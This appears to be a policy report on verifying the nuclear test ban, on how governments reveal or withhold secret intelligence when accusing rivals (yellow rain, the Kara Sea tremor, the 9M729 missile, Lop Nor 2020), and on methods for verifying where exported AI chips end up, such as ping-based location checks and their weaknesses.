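One doubt is whether 30 governments would ever vote to inspect a powerful state. Coxhead and Jepsen acknowledged that states had made little use of "anywhere-anytime" inspections under other treaties. They thought the test ban might do better because the shared network would usually have recorded the event already, so governments could dispute its cause but not easily deny that it had happened. Their argument is strong for a large tremor that many stations record, but much weaker for a very small test that only one country's instruments have detected.

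### Whether intelligence could count

For that kind of case, the United States wanted its own intelligence to be admissible. According to the American commentary, some states argued during the negotiations against authorising national technical means to verify the treaty, and against using the resulting information as grounds for an inspection, because they expected the countries with the best equipment to use it in a discriminatory way. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), also written for VERTIC, notes that others wanted the Council to treat requests containing such information differently from those based only on the IMS.

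The opponents had a serious point. The IMS gives every member the same records, including records from the country under suspicion. Only a few countries have reconnaissance satellites, so only they could choose what to photograph and which photographs to show. A country without satellites could not check an accusation based on those photographs or make one of its own.

The Americans had a good argument too. The IMS's stations are at published locations, so a cheater can plan around them. An inspection request must also give an estimated location, and geophysical instruments are poorly suited to searching 1,000 square kilometres. A satellite picture of a new tunnel entrance could show inspectors where to start, even if it proved nothing by itself.

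The United States got most of what it wanted. Article IV lets states use information from national technical means in a manner consistent with international law, wording taken from the 1972 treaties and later agreements. States with reservations added the words "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". The American commentary says the addition changes nothing legally, because respect for sovereignty was already a principle of international law. But a government that wanted to object could read it as support for the old Soviet case against photography from orbit. The treaty therefore lets members use national intelligence but does not settle which ways of collecting it are lawful.

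Under paragraph 37, a request for an inspection may rest on IMS data, on "relevant technical information" from lawful national means, or on both. A country may therefore ask for an inspection even if the IMS has detected nothing. According to the American commentary, national technical means include satellites, ships, aircraft, ground stations and a country's own seismic instruments. Members must not interfere with them, which under the commentary's interpretation forbids destroying, blinding or jamming them.

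The word "technical" appears to exclude reports from spies and defectors. The requirement that information be gathered lawfully would exclude photographs from illegal overflights like the U-2's. Members also keep the right to hide sensitive sites and information unrelated to testing, so a covered building is not in itself a violation.

The protocol sets a less obvious limit by requiring a request to include all the data on which it is based. A government that relies on a secret satellite has to show the Council what the satellite recorded. The United States had refused a similar disclosure in the dispute over missile test signals. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a country may not want to reveal its evidence, and that other countries may not understand or trust the evidence if they see it. A request based only on national intelligence would be lawful, but it would be hard to win the 30 Council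 votes needed to approve it. It would be easier to base the request on IMS data and narrow down the place with whatever intelligence the government is willing to disclose.

### What the network can detect

North Korea has set off the only nuclear explosions since the IMS was largely built. It tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the IMS detected all six, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*. Coxhead and Jepsen found that the data centre's bulletins on the first two tests were timely and accurate enough to use for verification, although only about 80 per cent of the stations were operating in 2009. They thought the 2006 explosion, which was small compared with the older nuclear powers' early tests, had shown that gas detectors were particularly valuable.

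North Korea's tests were a fair trial of the network's sensitivity and organisation. But North Korea announced them and wanted other countries to believe in them, so they show much less about how the network would perform against a government that muffled a bomb in a cavity and denied the test.

The best-known estimate for that case is from a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Chalmers and Wingo cite. To be 90 per cent confident of evading the IMS seismic network, a country would have to keep its explosion below the equivalent of 100 tons of TNT. That is a fiftieth of the five-kiloton limit that most experts in 1988 thought could be monitored, but the two figures measure slightly different things, so the real improvement is probably smaller.

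The 100-ton figure assumes a cautious cheater. A verifier who wanted to be 90 per cent sure of catching a single test could be that sure only at higher yields. But a series of tests is harder to hide. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, and the chances are independent, ten tests have only about a 35 per cent chance of all going unnoticed (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

Smaller explosions can still be useful. Chalmers and Wingo suggest that a country might confirm that an old warhead design still works with an explosion equivalent to a few tens of kilograms of TNT, but might need larger, more detectable tests to advance its designs significantly. The network therefore gives the least protection against states that already have tested designs, including Russia and China, the subjects of current American suspicions. Global Issues' *Resumption of Nuclear-Explosive Testing* (2025) describes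 older American intelligence assessments that both countries may have carried out experiments too small to detect from a distance.

The United States is also trying to improve detection on its own. It recently set off a large conventional explosive in a cavity about 300 metres underground at its Nevada test site to imitate a muffled nuclear test. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reported that the experiment was meant to help detect the kind of secret test that China is accused of conducting. Matthew Napoli, an official at the agency that runs the site, said the experiment had produced an enormous amount of data, according to the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

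Maintaining the IMS is a growing problem. The CTBTO has extended the life of major equipment but says it cannot keep using equipment past its useful life. In late 2025 member governments approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no nominal growth, which means a cut in real terms if prices rise.

### A working network without a treaty in force

The treaty names 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. All of them must ratify it before it can take effect, which would happen 180 days after the last one did so. By the autumn of 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Kommersant, but only 35 of the 44 had ratified it.

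The other nine include most of the world's nuclear powers. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present" (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

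The network is already operating, although the treaty has not entered into force. The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and its staff have run the stations and the data centre provisionally since then. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, and it completed the last of its 32 in December 2023, just after revoking its ratification. Robert Floyd, who heads the Commission's staff, told Kommersant that Russia still operated its stations and sent their data to Vienna. Monitoring has so far continued despite the political dispute that set back the treaty, but no binding treaty stops Russia or any other host from switching off its stations.

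Inspections cannot start in the same provisional way because the Executive Council that would approve them does not yet exist. For now, the CTBTO can only practise them. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a simulated inspection in Namibia, the first full exercise since 2014. The organisers hid evidence, but no nuclear material, and assigned groups to play the inspectors, the inspected country and the accuser. If the network detected something suspicious today, governments could study the data and question one another, but nobody could demand to visit the site. Floyd has made the same point about disputed claims and very small explosions, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026).

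Such disputes have become more urgent. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, but on 30 October 2025 President Trump announced on social media that it would resume testing because of other countries' programmes. *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, from the Arms Control Association, reports that he wanted to test "on an equal basis". In an interview the next day, he pointed to alleged underground explosions by Russia, China and others. A few days later the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty. The administration has said it will not ask the Senate to approve ratification.

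It was not clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions. Earlier in 2025 Brandon Williams, head of the agency responsible for American warheads, had told Congress, "I would not advise testing" (Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). When the government disclosed the Nevada experiment almost a year after Trump's announcement, it still had not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests.

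Russia and China deny testing in secret. In November 2025 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would test only in response to others, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was ready to help uphold the treaty (The Washington Times, 2025). In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. On 20 October the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complained that Washington was promoting ideas about a test ban that did not fit the treaty, and said the treaty had not entered into force mainly because the United States would not ratify it (Interfax). Floyd has warned that if one major nuclear power tests, other countries will very likely follow, including some that have never tested.

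## Accusing a rival on secret evidence

The American accusation that China has secretly tested nuclear weapons rests partly on unpublished evidence. Governments that accuse a rival of breaking an agreement often have to choose whether to reveal their evidence. If they release enough to convince others, the rival learns how they caught it and can hide better next time. If they withhold it, the rival can call the accusation propaganda, and other governments have no good way to tell whether it is.

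### The disclosure dilemma

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a "disclosure dilemma". An accuser gains when its evidence turns other governments against the violator, but loses when the violator, or anyone else who sees the evidence, adapts to avoid being watched. The dilemma arises only when both the gain and the loss would be substantial. The accuser loses little by publishing a satellite photograph of a nuclear plant, for example, if the violator can't afford to move the plant underground or already knows that satellites are watching it.

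Revealing secret evidence had large benefits and large drawbacks in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won him support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a promise. In a memorandum the following March, the CIA complained that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept the information secret.

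Intelligence agencies often try to escape the dilemma by "scrubbing" a finding, which means removing the details that reveal its source before publishing the conclusion. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Others often need those details to check the claim or act on it. The accuser also usually has a stake in the outcome, so an audience that sees only the conclusion has reason to suspect manipulation.

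Showing the full evidence to a few trusted allies avoids these problems but persuades too few people. For example, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency votes on how to respond to suspected nuclear weapons programmes. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. The accuser gives the details to a few vetted staff, who check them and publish only their conclusion. The organisation needs a reputation for impartiality and good, though not perfect, security. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but the systems still kept everyone else out. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) also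 considers such sharing critical to verification, although it creates risks for both the organisation and the intelligence agencies.

The arrangement has a political drawback, because governments with good intelligence still decide which violations to report. They may also have reasons for silence other than protecting sources. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by the same two researchers, argues that publicity can weaken a rule by showing how often countries break it. A government may therefore keep quiet despite having good evidence, or time an accusation to serve its own purposes.

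### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence from Southeast Asia that contained high levels of three mycotoxins, poisons that moulds produce. If he was right, the Soviet Union was violating the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the 1972 convention against biological and toxin weapons.

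Many of the reports came from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists in Laos. After the communist victory in 1975, Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a sticky yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs. They said it made people vomit blood and many died. The reports from Laos added up to 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981, according to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001). The Carter administration protested to Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union in 1979 and made the charge public after all three rejected it.

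The symptoms did not match any known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in American military intelligence, suggested that the cause was trichothecenes, a family of toxins made by fungi. A University of Minnesota laboratory then reported finding them on leaves and stems from Cambodia.

In March 1982 the State Department published a 32-page report, essentially an unclassified version of a secret intelligence estimate. The estimate conceded that the evidence of a Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense" but called the case "thoroughly convincing". The public could read the refugees' accounts and some of the laboratory results. The government kept satellite images and intercepted communications secret but said this evidence was compelling.

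The United Nations sent a group of experts to investigate, but Laos and Vietnam refused to let them in, and in December 1982 the group reported that it could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge. Meanwhile, a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, had looked at a yellow sample under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. American officials responded that the Soviets had added the pollen deliberately, to help the poison stay in victims' lungs.

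The pollen expert Joan Nowicke, of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, found that the pollen in the spots came from plants common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture. A weapon made in the Soviet Union should have been more uniform and contained pollen from different plants. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied bees in Thailand, thought the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984 he visited Thailand with the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and a Thai bee specialist. They watched wild honeybees, flying too high to be easily seen, shower an acre or more with yellow spots. Chinese villagers had mistaken the same kind of shower for poison in 1976.

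Bee droppings explained the yellow spots but did not settle the question of the toxins. The results in the table come from *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008).

| Laboratory | What it tested | Trichothecenes found |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims | In nearly 40 per cent |
| University of Minnesota | Blood and urine from 146 people in comparison groups | In 24 people |
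| US Army, Maryland | 251 environmental samples | None |
| Porton Down | About 50 environmental and 20 blood and urine samples | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 samples | None |

About one in six people in the comparison groups tested positive for trichothecenes. The rate among alleged victims was higher, but mouldy grain can contain these toxins, and the investigators had not established that the two groups ate the same food. The Minnesota laboratory had also worked with large amounts of trichothecenes for years, so contamination was a serious risk.

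Defenders of the charge argued that the toxins had broken down before the army and British laboratories tested the samples. Tucker cites a naval researcher who found that trichothecenes disappeared from leaf surfaces in less than a week. But that finding makes the strongest Minnesota result harder to believe, because the laboratory reported 143 parts per million of one toxin in material it received about seven months after the alleged attack. The army and Porton Down found none in portions of the same material.

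The interviews were also unreliable. Hmong camp leaders and interpreters had chosen the refugees to interview, leaving out people who had not seen an attack, and the questions assumed that an attack had taken place. In late 1983 a joint State and Defense Department team began checking the earlier accounts. A man who had described seeing six deaths now said that others had told him about them. A resistance leader said he had never experienced an attack in eight years of living on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks supposedly took place.

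In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on attacks against the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding, so secrecy hid the weakness of its argument as well as protecting intelligence sources. Meselson and Robinson learned of the finding from declassified telegrams.

The United States never withdrew the accusation. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, noted that it appeared again in that year's presidential report on Soviet violations. In 1991 Robert Gates, then nominated to head the CIA, admitted that the allegation about Afghanistan had been false. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons in Laos or Cambodia, apart from riot-control agents such as tear gas. Meselson was a leading participant in the dispute, and Tucker leaves open the possibility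 that Vietnamese or Laotian forces used some other, unidentified chemical. But no investigator recovered a contaminated shell or rocket, which is hard to explain if there were hundreds of attacks.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defended speaking out on imperfect evidence, arguing that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people. His argument supports calling for an investigation more than announcing its result. Tucker similarly suggests requiring much stronger proof for asking other countries to impose sanctions than for expressing concern or requesting an inspection.

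### The tremor in the Kara Sea

Early on 16 August 1997 a small tremor shook the bed of the Kara Sea, near the Russian nuclear test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the previous September. CIA analysts at first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, and American officials questioned Moscow about it. *The Washington Times* broke the story on 28 August. The same day, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997), Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, called the tremor "an ordinary earthquake". Russia also demanded an apology.

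American intelligence had unpublished evidence of activity at the test site that month, which probably explains why analysts were so suspicious of a tremor nearby. But the activity could not show where the tremor had happened, and scientists outside the government could work that out for themselves.

The prototype data centre of the test-ban network located the event automatically about an hour after it happened, even though the nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of operation. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, report that in later analysis, different assumptions about the structure of the earth gave different areas of uncertainty, but all of these lay at sea, in water about 400 metres deep. A secret test there would have required a huge drilling operation.

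Richards and Kim also used records from a research station in Finland that was not part of the treaty network. Earthquakes and explosions both produce fast P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. The gap was about eight seconds longer for the August event than for a Soviet nuclear test of 1990. If P waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4.5, each extra kilometre adds about a tenth of a second:

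1/4.5 − 1/8 ≈ 0.097 seconds per kilometre

8 / 0.097 ≈ 82 kilometres

The tremor was therefore about 80 kilometres further from the station than the test site was. Adding data from a station on Svalbard placed the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres south-east of the site, according to the technical report *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*. The P waves were also weak compared with the S waves, as in an earthquake, and a small aftershock followed about four hours later.

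Nilsen (1997) reported on 19 September that a classified US Air Force study had also concluded that the tremor was most likely an earthquake, and that an anonymous White House official had confirmed the study's main points. Other officials were still calling the event "unresolved" later that month. The Pentagon first allowed the data centre's director to present the records at a research meeting on 25 September, then withdrew permission. President Clinton had just sent the treaty to the Senate, and some critics were using the event to argue that the treaty could not be verified.

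George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked four outside experts to review the secret and seismic evidence. The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), issued on 4 November, reported their conclusion that the tremor was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. They would not say for certain that it was an earthquake. They also agreed with the CIA that Russia had conducted experiments related to nuclear weapons at the site in mid-August. Russia's atomic energy ministry had already told Bellona (1997), a Norwegian environmental group, that its work there did not violate the treaty. This could be true, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions, not all weapons experiments.

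The US government had taken more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. Yet the episode was good evidence that the treaty could be monitored. The tremor had a magnitude of only about 3.5, and Richards and Kim thought seismologists could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3. An ordinary nuclear explosion of about 50 tons would produce a magnitude 3 tremor, as would one of a few kilotons in a cavity large enough to muffle it fully.

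### The 9M729 missile

Missile tests leave no comparable public record. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a ground-launched cruise missile, but did not name the missile. Russia denied the accusation and complained that the accusation lacked details. More than three years later, an American official identified the missile as the 9M729.

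On 30 November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had disguised the violation. It first tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then to less than 500 from a mobile one. The treaty allowed fixed-launcher tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so neither kind of test obviously broke it. The case depended on knowing that both kinds of test used the same missile. Publishing that knowledge in 2014 would probably have helped Russia work out how closely the United States could observe its test range.

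NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge in December 2018, after President Trump had said that the United States would leave the treaty. In January 2019 Russia displayed a 9M729 canister and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but the display could not show how far the missile flew. The treaty ended that August with the United States and Russia still disagreeing about the facts.

### Lop Nor, June 2020

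In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a nuclear test at its Lop Nor site in Xinjiang on 22 June 2020. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave some evidence later that month, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Yeaw said the records did not fit an earthquake or mining, and that China had muffled the explosion in an underground chamber. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded" and said the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests.

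The station belongs to the international network, so the test-ban organisation could examine the same record. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. He said the network could detect events consistent with nuclear explosions of 500 tonnes or more. These two events were far smaller, and this data alone could not establish their cause.

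Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion", which does not fit easily with two events, although he may only have meant that it was not a series of quarry charges. The Romanian broadcaster B1 TV also reported, in *China bănuită de un test nuclear secret*, that some researchers thought the signal was too weak to prove a nuclear test.

A magnitude of 2.75 would mean an ordinary explosion of roughly 30 tons, or perhaps one or two kilotons with full muffling, by Richards and Kim's figures for the Russian Arctic. The figures may differ for the rock at Lop Nor. The muffling claim matters so much because the same faint signal could come from a militarily useful test or from something trivial. The signal was also about five or six times weaker than the one from the Kara Sea, which makes its P and S waves harder to compare.

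Thomas DiNanno, another American official, said the Chinese army hid the test because it knew it was breaking its commitments, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. Seismic records can't show a motive, so any evidence the United States has for this part of the charge must come from another source, such as an intercepted message or an informant. The government has not released any such evidence. Yeaw also mentioned looking at additional data but did not publish it.

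China had an easy reply because the United States made the accusation almost six years after the event and a few months after Trump had ordered new tests. The accusation could be true even if it served a political purpose. But without a treaty in force, no country can demand an inspection, so the dispute has not changed since February.

### Persuading other governments

The simplest way for a government to protect a source is to make the evidence less precise, for example by publishing a blurred photograph to hide how sharp its cameras are. This works best when the violation is large, like the Krasnoyarsk radar. The National Reconnaissance Office had doubted that pictures from a deliberately inferior satellite would prove a violation.

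Coarse evidence is much less convincing as proof of what happens inside a building. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that the factory had made the nerve agent VX for terrorists. Officials cited one secretly collected soil sample containing a chemical used to make VX, but they protected their source and persuaded few people abroad. As Tucker points out, no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had verified who handled the sample.

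Allies can see more of the evidence. Their support is useful, as NATO's was over the 9M729, but it is weaker as proof. Fourteen countries investigated yellow rain themselves, but only Canada, Britain and France publicly backed the American charge. The British minister Douglas Hurd did so in December 1982, almost a year after Porton Down had found the pollen. Most of the others kept quiet about their findings, partly because they feared damaging Soviet-American arms control. An ally's public position may therefore reflect its relations with the accuser more than its own evidence.

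Expert panels worked better in 1997. Tenet's experts could examine secret material and then contradict the first official judgment without revealing how the CIA watched the site. They were believable abroad because their finding went against the government's suspicion. If they had found Russia guilty, Moscow could have objected that they were all Americans chosen by the director of central intelligence.

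A confidential commission also shows the accused the evidence. The Standing Consultative Commission settled several disputes this way during the 1970s, when both governments wanted to keep the treaties. It had no impartial staff of the kind Carnegie and Carson recommend, so it could not resolve a flat disagreement about facts. The INF Treaty's commission met about the 9M729 but did not resolve that dispute. A neutral body also needs access to the site, which the UN experts lacked in the yellow rain case. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention now gives investigators the right to visit hospitals, refugee camps and the sites of alleged attacks, and to take samples.

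Open and commercial data come closest to removing the dilemma, because an accuser does not have to reveal its own source if an outsider can show the same thing. A Swedish company's satellite picture supported the American case at Krasnoyarsk in this way. Open data can also protect the accused, as seismic records protected Russia in 1997. Richards and Kim counted more than 10,000 seismic stations worldwide, most of them built to study earthquakes and the earth's interior, so no government can easily control what they record.

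Such evidence is not always available. Private researchers can observe a large building or a tremor from outside, but they find it much harder to establish the range of a cruise missile. Even at Lop Nor, where satellite images show new tunnels, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has exploded a nuclear device in one. The tunnels are consistent with both an American warning about future tests and the charge about 2020.

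The United States could narrow the dispute by publishing its recordings of the muffled conventional explosion in Nevada. Seismologists in other countries could then compare them with the 2020 signals from Kazakhstan, after allowing for the different rock, without seeing any American intelligence on China.

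## Tracking exported AI chips

Seismologists in any country can search public seismic records for a secret nuclear test, but no public instrument tracks AI chips after they are sold. The United States bars the sale of its most advanced chips to China, yet investigators have often discovered shipments there only months or years later. Researchers, chipmakers and members of Congress have therefore been working on ways to check where exported chips are.

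### The export controls and the smugglers

Advanced AI chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, and companies link thousands of them in data centres. A few American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips since October 2022 because the largest AI models need them and increasingly have abilities that matter for national security. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controls govern sales but do not verify where the chips end up.

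The Trump administration changed the export rules to let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, though Nvidia says it has stopped selling it there. Blackwell chips, one generation newer, are now the main concern.

Smugglers usually start with a legal export. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, described this pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* and said that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time.

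In August 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested the owner of a Californian server business, who is under indictment for allegedly routing more than $300 million of servers to China with false paperwork. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million were smuggled to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

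Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands a year if they tried (CNAS (2023)). The *Financial Times* later reported that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months of 2025. That year Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Criminal cases and newspaper investigations make that claim very hard to defend, but they do not show how much of China's computing power depends on smuggled chips.

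### Trackers, paperwork and inspections

In August 2025 a news agency reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Two people with direct knowledge of the tactic, quoted in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, said the authorities did this only with selected shipments already under investigation. The trackers can help prosecutors build cases against people who profit from illegal chip exports.

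A tracker works while the chips are in transit, which is when most smuggling happens. But it tracks the box rather than the chips, and smugglers who unpack and relabel the goods may find it. They have had a reason to look since the news report, much as the Soviets learned which mistakes to avoid from Kennedy's photographs of Cuba. Because the government hides trackers only in selected shipments, it also learns nothing from them about the rest.

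The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has other ways to check on chips. The table is based on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), which compares methods that the government or industry could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Smugglers can forge them |
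| Visiting the data centre | High | Inspectors are few and visits are expensive |
| Inspecting by live video | Medium | The owner can stage or fake the picture |
| Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips | High | American embassies would need storage and trained staff |
| Timing a chip's replies to a signal | High | The chip must be installed and connected |

Visits can also fail to detect smuggling. A 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works.

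Asking for random chips would make dummies less useful. The owner would have to send chips with particular serial numbers to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two, which is too little time to bring chips back from China. If an owner had sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 random ones would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those sold (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). But BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and it does not have one.

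### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification, also called delay-based verification, checks a chip's location over the internet. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early proposal, argued that software alone could implement it on chips in the near future. IAPS preferred it to satellite navigation because a position is harder to fake, even though the result is much less precise.

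Each chip contains a secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity. The check also needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. It has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
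4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the owner from recording an old reply and playing it back. The last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = (round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond) / 2

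Suppose an exporter is licensed to send a chip to Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the signed reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Even Hainan, China's large southern island, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. Signals travel about one and a half times as fast in air as in fibre, so a very cautious verifier would allow 900 kilometres, which still rules out Hainan.

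Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried this on rented machines using a public network of measuring devices. For a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, the fastest reply took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of the nearest device. Using 168 devices, they placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

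Timing a chip's replies can prove only that the chip is close to a landmark. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. A slow reply might therefore mean that the chip is in China, that it is on a congested network in Malaysia, or that its owner wants to hide something. The system works only if the rules require owners to produce a fast reply and someone follows up when they don't.

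### How the check can fail

Landmarks have to be close to the chips. In another of Alpay and Alpay's tests, on a machine in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres and could not rule out Reykjavik. The nearest reliable landmark placed one of their chips within 298 kilometres, which would be enough to tell southern Malaysia from China but not northern Vietnam from the Chinese provinces across the border. Avellar and Grunewald suggest putting more servers near countries with a high risk of smuggling. An attacker who took control of a landmark could falsify its measurements.

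Slack in the timing creates a bigger problem. Replies from an honest chip pass through its computer's software and the internet, and some take longer than others. If the verifier accepts only the fastest, it will accuse honest owners. If it accepts slow ones, an owner could keep the chip in China and use a relay in Malaysia to pass messages back and forth. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate the distance such a relay could hide as:

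hidden distance = (slowest accepted time − fastest honest time) × 200 km per millisecond / 2

Each millisecond of slack therefore hides about 100 kilometres of cable. In their simulation of an ordinary 5G mobile network, the slack was 39.28 milliseconds, enough by this formula to hide a relay of more than 3,900 kilometres. That estimate favours the attacker because it assumes every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one. The simulated verifier rejected every reply relayed over 2,000 kilometres.

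The researchers then simulated a 5G service designed for short, steady delays, which reduced the slack to 2.60 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. They assumed the radio was built into the same package as the chip, so the reply would never pass through the owner's computer. They simulated a single chip on an otherwise empty network, so the result is evidence of what a new chip might achieve but offers little information about chips already sold.

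Their cut-off would reject one honest reply in a thousand, so a system that checked 100,000 chips once a day would raise about 100 false alarms every day. To avoid this, they would report a chip only if it failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that often in any 1,000 checks. At one check a day, a chip that failed every time would be caught in nine days, but catching one whose relay caused only one failure in 50 would take well over a year. More frequent checks would shorten the wait.

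An owner who extracted the secret key would not need a relay. Any computer near the landmark could sign the replies, with no added delay, while the chip worked in China. The keys in today's Nvidia chips belong to a security system called Confidential Compute. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design the system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which every owner has. Such an attack needs specialised laboratory equipment, which would deter a small reseller but perhaps not a state.

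Owners might also try to reinstall old firmware, the chip's built-in software, to remove the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the protection against this in chips such as the H100 is probably not secure enough, so the method could require new chips. It estimates that ping-based tracking would take two to four years to set up, while Avellar and Grunewald think one year is possible. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), stronger physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

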